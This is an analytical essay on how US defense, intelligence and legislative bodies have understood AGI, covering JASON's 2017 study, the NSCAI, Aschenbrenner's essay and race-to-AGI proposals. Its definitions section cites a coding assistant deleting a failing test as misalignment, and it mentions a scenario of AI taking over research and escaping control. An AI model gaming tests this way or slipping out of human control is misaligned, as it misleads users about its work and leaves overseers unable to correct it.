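# How National Security Establishments Understand Advanced AI

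## The institutions, their vocabulary and their early assessments

A national security establishment consists of a state's defense, intelligence and foreign-policy agencies, along with the legislators, advisers and research centers that work closely with them. In the United States and allied countries, people in these institutions disagree about how to respond to AI systems that may come to match or exceed human ability across most mental work. Some think their country must have such systems before a rival does. Some think the subject distracts from the limited but useful AI that armed forces could adopt today. Others fear a catastrophe, and still others distrust every forecast and want governments to prepare for several possible futures.

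The argument is new. As recently as 2021, the U.S. government, to the extent that it had an official position, held that human-level AI was decades away and gave it little attention.

### Who does what

A defense ministry buys weapons and software and puts them into service. The US Department of Defense, often called the Pentagon, was doing this with AI well before chatbots. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018) reports that US operations in Iraq and Syria already involved algorithms meant to identify targets faster. Defense officials tend to ask whether a system works and whether troops can rely on it. They use test and evaluation to find out, which means measuring what a system can do and how it fails before anyone depends on it.

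Intelligence agencies such as the CIA estimate other countries' capabilities and intentions. Leaders most want them to provide strategic warning, which is notice of a major threat early enough to change policy. A foreign ministry (in Washington, the State Department) negotiates with other governments, as in the talks on autonomous weapons that the United Nations has hosted since 2014. Legislators control funding and can order the other institutions to act. Congress does much of this through the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual law that sets defense policy. The Commerce Department is also part of this group because it controls exports of advanced chips and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates the most capable AI models.

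The government also has advisers. RAND, MITRE and IDA run federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), private nonprofit bodies that the government sponsors for long-term analysis. Congress appoints temporary commissions, and the Pentagon has put technical questions to JASON, a panel of independent scientists, for decades. None of these advisers can give orders. They matter because they publish and the agencies mostly don't, so much of what outsiders know about official thinking on AI comes from them.

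### What the words mean

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI that performs at least as well as people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of job, such as reading X-rays or playing chess. *Superintelligence* is AI well above human ability in nearly all domains. This term can now be confusing, because since September 2026 the US administration has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, whatever its ability. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so what counts as frontier changes every few months.

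*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug is a minor example. *Loss of control* means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them. Misalignment can lead to loss of control, but a misaligned system that its operators can switch off is only a defective product. Strategists also use *decisive advantage* to mean a lead so large that rivals can neither resist nor catch up.

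Officials who disagree about whether AGI is near sometimes disagree only about what the term means. A White House report of October 2016 defined AGI as a system whose behavior is "at least as advanced as a person" in every kind of mental work, according to Slator, a trade publication for translators. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, set a much higher standard in 2024, saying that AGI "would usurp the sharpest human minds at every task" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024). Suppose that a company builds a system that matches ordinary accountants, programmers and analysts at their work but not the best people in each field. An official using the White House definition could say that AGI had all but arrived, and one using the commission's could say that it was nowhere in sight, without either being wrong about what the system can do.

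### Why officials' beliefs matter

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that one often cannot explain what a state does without knowing what its leaders believe about the world and about other states. Two leaders with the same rival and the same intelligence will choose differently if one sees an aggressor whom only strength will deter and the other sees a frightened state that will take strength for a threat. Jervis also drew on psychology to argue that people fit new evidence into what they already believe. He did not think this was simply irrational, since nobody can interpret ambiguous evidence without some prior idea of what it might mean, but it does make beliefs hard to change.

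Evidence about AI is similarly ambiguous. In their foreword to *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner write that "what decision-makers believe AI can do matters as much as a model's abilities." Shanahan is a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's early AI programs, and Reiner heads the Institute for Security and Technology. They worry about officials treating AI as a war-winning weapon in one domain while dismissing it in another. They also cite a warning from Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon's long-serving strategist, that misjudging a rival's strength is less dangerous than misjudging whether one's own institution can adapt to a change already underway.

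### JASON looks at AGI, 2016–2017

In 2016 the Pentagon's research and engineering office asked JASON about AGI. The office complained that intelligent machines still failed in messy, open environments, and concluded that "we must develop the science base for general machine intelligence". Over three days that summer, the panel heard briefings from academics and military researchers, as well as from Peter Norvig of Google and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist known for his warnings about advanced AI. All the briefings were unclassified.

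The outcome, JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), was a bucket of cold water. The Pentagon had posed four questions:

- Had the breakthroughs arrived that would let machines acquire knowledge in a general way? "Generally speaking, no," the panel answered; progress was broad but went one domain at a time.
- Could machines now reason and plan in large, uncertain settings? Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large sets of data, had helped in some of them, above all with self-driving cars. The panel did not count that as a step toward general intelligence.
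- Did scientists understand human social cognition well enough to build machines that users would trust? No, although the panel saw considerable potential in systems that represent a user's goals and plans.
- Could anyone verify that AI agents would do what their makers wanted? The methods for doing so were immature.

The scientists wrote that, to most computer scientists, the claimed existential threats from AI seemed "at best uninformed". They said these fears concerned AGI, which they defined, with a footnote to Wikipedia, as the ability to perform any intellectual task that a human can. They also associated AGI with machines that sustain long-term goals of their own. They argued that nobody had built such a machine, that AGI was a small research area that received more attention than its results justified, and that the techniques behind the current boom might affect it "only modestly".

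History seemed to support the panel. Chess had looked like a game of subtle human strategy until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov with a modest amount of chess knowledge and an enormous amount of fast search. That same year a *New York Times* article suggested that a computer able to beat a human champion at Go would be a sign of something close to real intelligence. Google's AlphaGo beat a champion in 2016, but JASON thought that this win, too, involved no breakthrough in general machine cognition. So the scientists advised the Pentagon to keep its AGI research "modest" and to put serious money into AI that augments people. They also objected to the phrase "autonomous weapons", which they thought led the public to confuse a machine that follows complicated rules with one that sets its own aims.

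The Federation of American Scientists (2017) publicized the study, and the press took the strongest reading of it, as in Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*. That reading went a little further than the panel had, because the panel's finding of "no present signs" of a revolution in AGI described the situation in 2016.

Even so, the central judgment has aged badly. The panel looked for AGI among the few researchers who used the name and treated deep learning as a separate enterprise, but the general-purpose models of 2026 came out of deep learning. The panel very nearly recognized this possibility. Beside a photograph of a street musician, it remarked that no existing system could discuss whether a passer-by was about to put money in the tip bag, but added that deep learning might well manage it with a large enough set of data on human activity.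 Ordinary chatbots can now handle questions of that kind.

Other parts of the study hold up much better. The panel warned that deep learning was weak on what engineers call the "ilities", such as reliability, verifiability and "attackability", because these networks fail in ways that people have little intuition for. It told the Pentagon to test AI systems outside the boundary of expected behavior, since some errors in the field do more harm than others and designers rarely anticipate the worst ones. It also foresaw that only large organizations with huge data sets and banks of processors could do cutting-edge research.

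### The National Security Commission on AI, 2018–2021

JASON's indifference to AGI was common at the time. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2019), an FFRDC, said at the start of a study of AI that it would address "Narrow AI not General AI". The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) began work in spring 2019.

Congress had created the commission in the defense authorization act passed in 2018. The law required it to study competitiveness, research investment, the workforce, the risks of military use, ethics and "the future evolution of AI", according to NSCAI's *Preface*. The law's five-part definition of AI, which NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context* reproduces, included any artificial system "designed to think or act like a human", so AGI was well within the commission's remit.

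The Washington Times (2021) reported that members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce picked the fifteen commissioners. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google also served. Their companies sell computing to governments, which is relevant to the commission's spending recommendations. The commissioners approved their report unanimously and submitted it on March 1, 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021).

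The message was about readiness and China. "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era," wrote Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*. They called China a peer in many areas of AI and took seriously its ambition to lead the world within a decade. The worst shortage, in their view, was of people in government who understood the technology. In NSCAI's *Final Report* the commissioners asked for, among much else:

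- armed forces and intelligence agencies that were "AI-ready" by 2025
- a Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice president
- a Digital Service Academy to train government technologists
- $32 billion a year in non-defense AI research by 2026
- a lead of at least two generations over China in microelectronics

NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) discusses AGI in a few lines under the heading "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence". It says that existing systems have "narrow and deep competencies", whereas people carry skills from one task to another and reason with common sense. It expects more general AI to have an enormous effect on the economy, society and security. It describes breakthroughs as "decades away and in no way guaranteed", but says the United States "should not shy away" from working toward them. The final report keeps the heading and the contrast with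 human abilities, but its executive summary does not mention AGI.

That summary also doesn't mention loss of control or misalignment. The commissioners did worry about catastrophe, but of a kind already familiar to defense officials. In NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, they warned that AI would speed up combat, leave less time for de-escalation and perhaps start a war by accident when machines or people misread a signal. They wanted the United States to declare that only humans may authorize nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to do the same. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, a position that Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasts with the view of human rights and arms control groups. They argued that states had not even agreed on a definition, that inspectors would need access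 to the code inside other countries' weapons, and that Russia and China would probably not keep their promises.

These institutions treated failures of the AI itself as a reliability problem. Systems were brittle near the limits of their competence, and NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* calls for an entirely new type of testing. They stressed that if AI behaved unpredictably, leaders would not adopt it and Congress would not fund it, so they seem to have worried mainly that the United States would end up with too little AI.

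One commissioner, Jason Matheny, later president of RAND, had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a center for research on existential risk, so ignorance does not explain the gap. Perhaps the commission was reluctant to take up a subject it considered decades away because it sought consensus among fifteen people, most of them worried about China.

Congress quickly acted on part of the program. By NSCAI's own account, Congress had already adopted "a number of our recommendations" in the defense act for fiscal 2021 before the final text appeared. That act set up a task force to plan a shared national pool of computing power and data for AI researchers. The biggest item followed in August 2022, when the CHIPS and Science Act provided about $52 billion for the semiconductor industry. Schmidt and Work had suggested perhaps $35 billion, and others had also asked for funding. The nuclear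 pledge became policy but not law at that point, when the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop". Neither the Technology Competitiveness Council nor the academy existed when the commission closed in October 2021.

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges* (2023) took up the commission's call for new testing methods. Yet in September 2026, Shanahan and Reiner wrote that the government still lacked independent capacity to test AI and that the Pentagon had spent years trying to close this gap.

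As for "decades away", less than six years have passed, and general-purpose models already carry skills across fields in the way the draft described as uniquely human. The commissioners had some of the evidence. They marveled at systems whose prose was almost indistinguishable from a person's, and conceded that few would have predicted it five years earlier. Their footnote cites *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, an early large language model. The commissioners classed the paper as an advance in language, but its main finding, stated in its title, was that one model could take on many different tasks after seeing a handful of examples.

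## How the belief that AGI is near spread among officials after 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, two years after the commission reported. The model could pass a bar exam and write working software, and anyone with $20 a month could try it. Officials who wanted to know what came next had few people in government to ask. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had said for years that they were trying to build AGI, and many of the people who had thought carefully about when it might arrive worked for those companies or had recently left them.

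Officials' beliefs about AGI after 2023 are hard to determine, because an official can talk about AGI without expecting it, expect it without doing anything about it, or prepare for it while doubting that it will come. Headlines often omit these distinctions.

### Briefings and forums, 2023–2024

The companies quickly gained access to senior officials and lawmakers. On May 4, 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House. Later that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to about sixty members of the House at a private dinner hosted by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican who became Speaker that fall. Altman then told a Senate subcommittee that the technology could "go quite wrong" and asked for an agency to license the most powerful models.

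In July, defense and intelligence officials gave the whole Senate its first classified briefing on AI. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, followed it with nine closed "AI Insight Forums". Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg came to the first, along with union leaders and civil rights advocates. Schumer held the last two on December 6, one on "doomsday scenarios" and the other on national security.

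In May 2024, Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap for AI legislation. They noted that people disagreed about what AGI was, and asked Senate committees to define it and assess how likely it was and how dangerous it would be. The senators did not answer these questions themselves, but raising them was a real change from three years earlier, when Congress's own commission left AGI out of its executive summary.

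### "Situational Awareness", June 2024

A few weeks later, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) put a date on the idea, calling AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Axios (*Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024) described the 165-page paper as a synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley. Aschenbrenner himself listed "SF-gossip" among his sources.

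His argument counts orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimated that the computing power companies put into their best models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or slightly more than tripling. He estimated that better algorithms, which get the same result from less computing, added another half an order a year. Together, these would increase "effective" computing power tenfold a year, or ten-thousandfold in four years. He also counted gains from what he called "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use the ability it already has, such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out a task with tools.

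He judged GPT-2, from 2019, to be about as able as a preschooler, and GPT-4, from four years later, about as able as a smart high-school student. He reasoned that if inputs grew by a similar amount over four more years, ability should make a similar jump and reach roughly the level of AGI.

The multiplication is sound, and outsiders could at least roughly check the growth in computing. The step from inputs to abilities is weak, because the arithmetic doesn't show how much a tenfold increase in inputs improves ability, or whether "preschooler" and "high-schooler" are points on a scale that a machine moves along.

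Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would follow AGI. He expected companies to run hundreds of millions of copies of an AGI system as AI researchers, and to make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. (At half an order of magnitude a year, a decade of progress is a 100,000-fold gain.) He thought the resulting superintelligence would give whoever had it first "a decisive economic and military advantage". He accused the laboratories of all but handing their secrets to China, and predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running its own AGI project from the secure rooms where officials handle classified material.

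This second half probably explains why people in national security read a long essay about computing trends. It described a rival, stolen secrets and a deadline, which they knew how to think about. The title also suited them, because pilots and soldiers have long used "situational awareness" to mean knowing what is going on around them. AI researchers had used the term for a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, as Fortune (2025) noted.

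Within two months, Kannegieter (2024) published a rebuttal aimed at policymakers, *AI Timelines and National Security*, on Lawfare, a website about national security law. He argued that language models could not reason and that scaling them up would not fix this. He pointed out that GPT-4 got fewer than one in ten sums right once the numbers reached five digits, and that the best model scored 43 percent on a set of abstract puzzles on which people averaged 84 percent. He also complained that Aschenbrenner mentioned hallucination, the models' tendency to make things up, only once.

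Most of Kannegieter's technical case has not held up. The models of 2026 can work through long problems in mathematics and programming that nobody had written out for them, and they gained this ability largely by the route Aschenbrenner described. Kannegieter's other objection has held up better. He feared that leaders who believed in an existential contest that would be settled within a few years could justify almost anything to win it, and he recalled what the domino theory had led the United States to do in Vietnam. He also noted that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund built on the same thesis. By October 2025 it was a hedge fund of about $1.5 billion.

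In May 2026 the blogger Philipp Dubach reviewed the essay's predictions in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found that the ones about computing and energy had held up much better than the ones about politics. The government had not taken over the laboratories. It had loosened export controls and left room for commercial deals, though Aschenbrenner had expected it to tighten restrictions. His date for a government project has not arrived, so he may still be right about that. But if officials had fully accepted the essay's argument in 2024, they would presumably have started by tightening restrictions.

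### Buchanan and Ellis, 2025

On March 4, 2025, the New York Times published a podcast episode titled "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". In it, Ezra Klein interviewed Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown academic who had been the Biden White House's special adviser on AI. Klein said people from AI labs and government kept telling him AGI was about to arrive. Buchanan said he didn't love the term, but that it would fit systems likely to appear within a few years, probably while Donald Trump was president.

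The title of Klein's interview with Buchanan claims much more than the interview supports. Buchanan was only one official, and a former one by then, and Klein did not name the others he had in mind. Lee (2025) wrote in *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* that Buchanan had been trying to persuade "journalists, policymakers, and anyone who will listen" to take the possibility more seriously, which would hardly have been necessary if the government already knew AGI was coming. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims made for deep learning, attributed the excessive certainty to Klein. Marcus agreed that AGI would matter enormously when it came, but thought it would probably take longer.

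AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* gives a less charitable reading of the same episode, citing it as evidence that both the Biden and Trump administrations acted as "chief enabler" of the companies racing to AGI. The institute, which is critical of the industry, thinks that talk of an unstoppable race gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the harms of existing AI. It may be right, but a government that only wanted American companies to beat Chinese ones would have helped them in much the same way, so the help is weak evidence of whether officials expected AGI soon.

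Four months later a serving intelligence official, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis, told The Washington Times (2025) on the record that it was "still unclear" when AGI might arrive. He thought it could be "a true game changer, if it emerges", for intelligence work and for national security generally. The newspaper left out his "if" in the opening of its story, which said the CIA was preparing for a game changer "to emerge and upend the spy business".

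The plan Ellis described did not depend on a forecast. To avoid technological surprise, the agency's science directorate and in-house laboratories, along with In-Q-Tel, the venture capital fund that invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies, were looking at several possible routes to AGI, which he would not name. He also admitted that the intelligence agencies had historically not watched technological and economic targets closely enough. Buchanan disliked the term AGI but expected the kind of system it describes. Ellis gave no date, but his agency was spending money and staff time on the possibility.

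### The channels of influence

Buchanan told Klein that AI was unusual among revolutionary technologies because the Pentagon had not paid for it. Officials had direct knowledge of nuclear weapons and the early internet because the government was the customer, but they had to learn about AI from outsiders. The evidence on how they did so is uneven.

The movement of people between AI companies and government is the easiest part of this spread to document. In April 2024 Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI. In June 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels, including OpenAI's chief product officer and Meta's chief technology officer. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, moved in the other direction, joining OpenAI's board in 2024.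 Appointing someone who takes AGI seriously adds one such person to the government, but it is not evidence that the newcomer changed any colleague's mind. Some officials who expected AGI, including Buchanan, also did not come from AI laboratories.

AI defense contractors have also notably increased their spending on political influence (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). This is good evidence that officials hear from these companies, but poor evidence that the companies convince them AGI is near, because a firm can sell the Pentagon a targeting system without persuading anyone of that.

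Fellowships have drawn more suspicion than the evidence so far supports. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit set up in 2022, places people with technical knowledge in congressional offices and federal agencies. One of its main funders, Open Philanthropy, has also paid for a great deal of work on catastrophic risks from AI, and critics infer that the fellows bring the funder's worries with them. This could well be true, but a list of placements doesn't show it. Showing it would take something like a bill that follows a fellow's memo, or a senator who says that a fellow was persuasive.

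Nobody without a clearance can say whether the officials who gave the Senate a classified briefing in July 2023 mentioned AGI. There is more public evidence about Schumer's forums, because the roadmap that he and his colleagues wrote afterward discusses AGI by name. But the senators had also been reading the news and using chatbots, so their attention to AGI can't be attributed to the forums alone.

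Some officials have said publicly what they read. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance said in an interview that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI systems take over AI research and events run out of control. The evidence that officials read Aschenbrenner's essay is less direct, but people who write for policymakers were reading it. *America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, links in its footnotes to the essay, to a post by Ivanka Trump recommending it, and to the 2024 report in which the US-China commission asked Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like" program to reach AGI. The commission made that request five months after Aschenbrenner predicted a government project, which suggests that his essay influenced it but doesn't establish that it did. A copy of the Gladstone report is also on the website of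 Prince William County, Virginia, where local officials have been arguing about data centers.

Finally, officials use the models themselves. Ellis said that the CIA was bringing them onto its classified networks, and that staff who did not use them daily were "not going to be successful". Analysts used AI to process large volumes of information and speed up translation. Watching a tool improve every few months could easily make people readier to believe in AGI, though someone who spends the day correcting machine translations might see AI as a useful but fallible office tool. Ellis did not say which effect he had seen.

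### The "Super Intelligence" order, September 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", on September 29, 2026, the same day technology executives signed a voluntary accord with him. The order requires executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes a clause under which the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms.

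According to the Washington law firm Wiley Rein's alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, the order does not change the wording of existing statutes, regulations, contracts or grants. Super Intelligence (SI) has the same meaning as AI, which the statute that Trump's lawyers cited defines as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set. The new term therefore covers even spam filters. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sixty days, until November 28, to propose a legal definition of SI.

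Agencies have mostly complied, though inconsistently. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders staff to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that an October cable extended the change to emails, speeches and job titles. In November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to *Pentagon Renames AI Unit to Super Intelligence Office* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. But Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found a State Department page that announces a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. Half of the twelve science projects in one Energy Department announcement still had "AI" in their names.

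The new name may mean that the administration thinks superintelligence has arrived, since the order says current systems "increasingly represent" a new era of it. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), instead called the order an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". Trump's own remarks fit either account. Giella reports that on December 4 he said the technology might sometimes be "too super" and called for a little care, then praised the new name as far more accurate than the old one. He may have been worried about losing control of AI, or he may only have been playing on the word "super".

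The order makes it harder to find out what officials believe. A historian who searches federal documents for "superintelligence" to see when the government began to take it seriously will find an enormous jump in October 2026, mostly in documents about chatbots, procurement and grant programs. An analyst who wants to warn that a rival is close to AI well above human ability no longer has an obvious word for it, and a reader may mistake the warning for a routine note about software. The industry usually writes the term as one word and the White House as two, but this difference only helps in writing. Since September 2026, a date, a description of what the system can do or a budget line has been better evidence of what officials believe than the term itself.

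The order does not bind members of Congress, and some have kept the older meaning. Lieu, who had hosted Altman's dinner in 2023, said in December that Congress would not say "SI" unless it meant a model that was close to superintelligence or had reached it. That same week Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency and asked Congress to ban superintelligence, evidently using the word in its older sense.

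## The view that AGI is a prize to be won first

Some of the people in Washington who expect AGI want the United States to build it before China does. They think it would add to nearly every kind of national power: the economy would grow faster, weapons laboratories would have millions of extra researchers, and spy agencies could finally read everything they collect. They also think the advantage would grow, because AGI could do the research that leads to better AGI, so a country that came second might never catch up and would have to accept the winner's terms.

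Michael Kuiken, a former Senate aide who sits on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), said in November 2024 that the United States would be at "a perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China reached AGI first, The Washington Times reported. The commission had just made this view its official advice to Congress.

### The commission's "Manhattan Project", November 2024

In USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) the commissioners made 32 recommendations, on matters as varied as duty-free parcels and Hong Kong's banks. They marked ten as the most important and put AGI first. Congress, they wrote, should "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. They asked for two specific things:

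- authority and money for the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies
- a "DX rating" for AI equipment, the highest priority in the system that lets defense orders jump the queue at suppliers

The proposal is much more modest than its name suggests. Kuiken told Axios (2025) that AI companies would do the work under contract, as he said companies had for the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. He also said the commissioners had mostly left the details to the executive branch.

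All twelve commissioners voted for the report, after six public hearings with 59 witnesses and classified briefings. The vote covered the whole report, so it is weak evidence that all twelve thought AGI was close. The AGI proposal seems to have started with one member, Kuiken, who told Axios that he had "put this idea on the table". The commission had held its hearing on emerging technologies that February. The transcript, USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), lists seven commissioners, not including Kuiken. An analyst from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, testified there about China's AI investment, main institutions and regulations.

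The supporting chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), contains plenty of evidence that China wants to lead in AI. The commissioners cited a 2017 national plan to lead the world by 2030, more than $150 billion in state-led chip investment over a decade, and about fifty companies building models. They also judged that the United States was ahead in advanced chips, computing power and models, and that each country had some advantages in data. They quoted an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, and a guess by Alibaba's chairman that Chinese AI developers were at least two years behind.

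None of this is evidence of a Chinese race to AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed this out the day the report was published, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the report's 793 pages, all in the commissioners' recommendations to build it. Yet Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely read the 2017 plan as ordinary industrial policy, with a target of a one-trillion-yuan AI industry by 2030. He compared Helberg's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist. He added that he couldn't rule out a Chinese race.

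Lovely also found embarrassing errors in the commissioners' text, such as references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3" and to OpenAI as "a closed model". These errors suggest that nobody with much technical knowledge checked the text, but they aren't evidence either way about what China is doing.

Kuiken's answer to the lack of evidence was not to wait for it. He said he had told his colleagues to assume that China might surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them. The Chinese company DeepSeek then released a surprisingly strong model in January 2025, and that May Kuiken said of the Chinese, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain" (The Washington Times (2025)). This assumption can't be refuted, since a Chinese breakthrough would confirm it and silence would be consistent with a hidden program. It makes more sense as a reason to take precautions,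 provided they require few resources and don't provoke what they are meant to guard against.

The commissioners have since put other recommendations first. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opens with a proposal for a single agency to enforce export controls and sanctions. In August 2026 Kuiken, by then vice chair, called a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation, according to the Shanghai news site Guancha in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026). But the commissioners still believed in winning, and wrote in 2025 that whoever led in quantum technology and AI would "control the encryption of the digital economy", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

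### The Special Competitive Studies Project's memo, January 2025

Two months after the commission reported, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) made a fuller case to the incoming administration. Eric Schmidt had founded SCSP, a nonprofit, to carry on the work of the National Security Commission on AI. SCSP's *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team* compared the two countries on three levels.

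| Level | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Current technology | Most of the world's foundation models; almost nine times China's private AI investment in 2023 | DeepSeek's V3 model, reportedly better than OpenAI's GPT-4o |
| National ambition | No named AGI program; a $2 billion Pentagon research campaign, announced in 2018 | Two Beijing institutes that openly aim at AGI; the goal of leading in AI by 2030 |
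| Infrastructure | Half of the largest data centers; nearly half of global chip sales; three firms with over 60 percent of the cloud market | About twice the electricity output; over 3 million 5G base stations; more than $100 billion pledged for chips |

SCSP concluded that the United States led in model performance but that China was "more organized to pursue AGI". That conclusion depends heavily on the comparison of national ambition, which has the weakest evidence. SCSP named two institutes without giving their budgets, and it looked for government programs, which was bound to undercount the effort of a country where nearly all the work is done by private companies. The electricity gap is a better reason for concern, although the relevant measure for AI is the power a country can spare for data centers rather than the total it generates.

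SCSP wanted the government to pursue several "moonshots" at once, which it thought affordable because AGI is not purely a contest of hardware. It proposed a computing cluster on a military base in the Washington area, with a general in charge, as in Operation Warp Speed, the crash program for Covid vaccines. It also wanted the National Security Council to prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that a rival had turned into weapons against the United States.

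Schmidt soon took a different position. In March 2025, he, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety warned that a Manhattan Project-style push for AGI could backfire, and proposed deterrence and international cooperation instead (Fortune, 2025).

### Testing the argument

Neither USCC nor SCSP set out the reasoning step by step. A crash program seems to need four premises:

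1. AGI is feasible soon.
2. The first country to build it gains a lasting lead.
3. That country can hold the lead against copying and theft.
4. The state can speed up its arrival.

How soon AGI is feasible depends on how it is defined. SCSP used a scale from researchers at Google DeepMind, on which "competent" AGI matches the median skilled adult at most mental tasks and "superhuman" AGI outperforms everybody. It expected the next level in 2025, citing a blog post by Sam Altman and an article by SCSP's own chief executive. The commissioners' standard is much higher, at or near the top of that scale. (Their definition also covers systems "as good as or better than" people, and Lovely reasonably asked which they meant.) Given what the models of 2026 can do, the claim that competent AGI is near is now fairly easy to defend. But software at that level probably wouldn't give a country a permanent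 lead. An argument is inconsistent if it uses the low standard to show that AGI is close and the high one to show that it is decisive.

The case for a lasting lead relies mostly on AGI automating AI research. Suppose AGI makes that research ten times faster, and the United States builds it a year before China. By the time China builds its first AGI, the Americans have made ten years of progress at the old rate. If Chinese research then speeds up by the same factor, the Americans stay one year ahead, with each year now worth ten years of progress at the old rate. That lead could be decisive, unless the discoveries start to run out or China can copy them.

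The commissioners' chapter gives evidence both for and against the idea that leads compound. They described how Nvidia's chips and its CUDA software reinforce each other: programmers learn CUDA because everyone has the chips, and companies buy the chips because everyone knows CUDA. As a counterexample, they cited Huawei, which lost access to Google's licensed version of Android in 2019. Western critics dismissed Huawei's replacement, but five years later it was running on over 900 million devices.

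Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist whose comment Lovely appended to his article, asked what the winner would do with a year's lead. It could hack Chinese laboratories, bomb them, sell China a license, or enjoy the growth until the Chinese systems arrived. Gwern thought the United States could well reach AGI first, since it is "easy to win a race when only one side is racing", but that a visible American success would prompt China to start racing. He drew on the physicist Steve Hsu, a longtime China hawk who had returned from meetings in Shanghai and Beijing convinced that the Chinese were content to follow a few years behind and produce everything more cheaply. This is one traveler's impression, from before DeepSeek's success. Gwern's question is still a good one, and SCSP's memo comes closest to an answer in its list of attack options, which covers only systems already weaponized against the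 United States.

Other critics think that the first breakthrough matters less than diffusion, meaning how widely a country puts a technology to use. An essay on Lawfare rejects the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" and treats it as a general-purpose technology, valuable through its many applications. Girishankar (2026) likewise argued that no single breakthrough wins a technology race. In 2024 the USCC's commissioners had some reassurance from a study that found China struggling to adopt AI at scale. By March 2026, the commission's researchers were warning in *Two Loops* (USCC, 2026) that China could build an advantage by running open models in its factories and collecting the data, even if American chip controls succeeded. Those who see AGI as a prize can reply that it would speed up its own diffusion, since it could do much of the work of installing and adapting itself. This may be true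 of offices, but factories and power lines will take longer.

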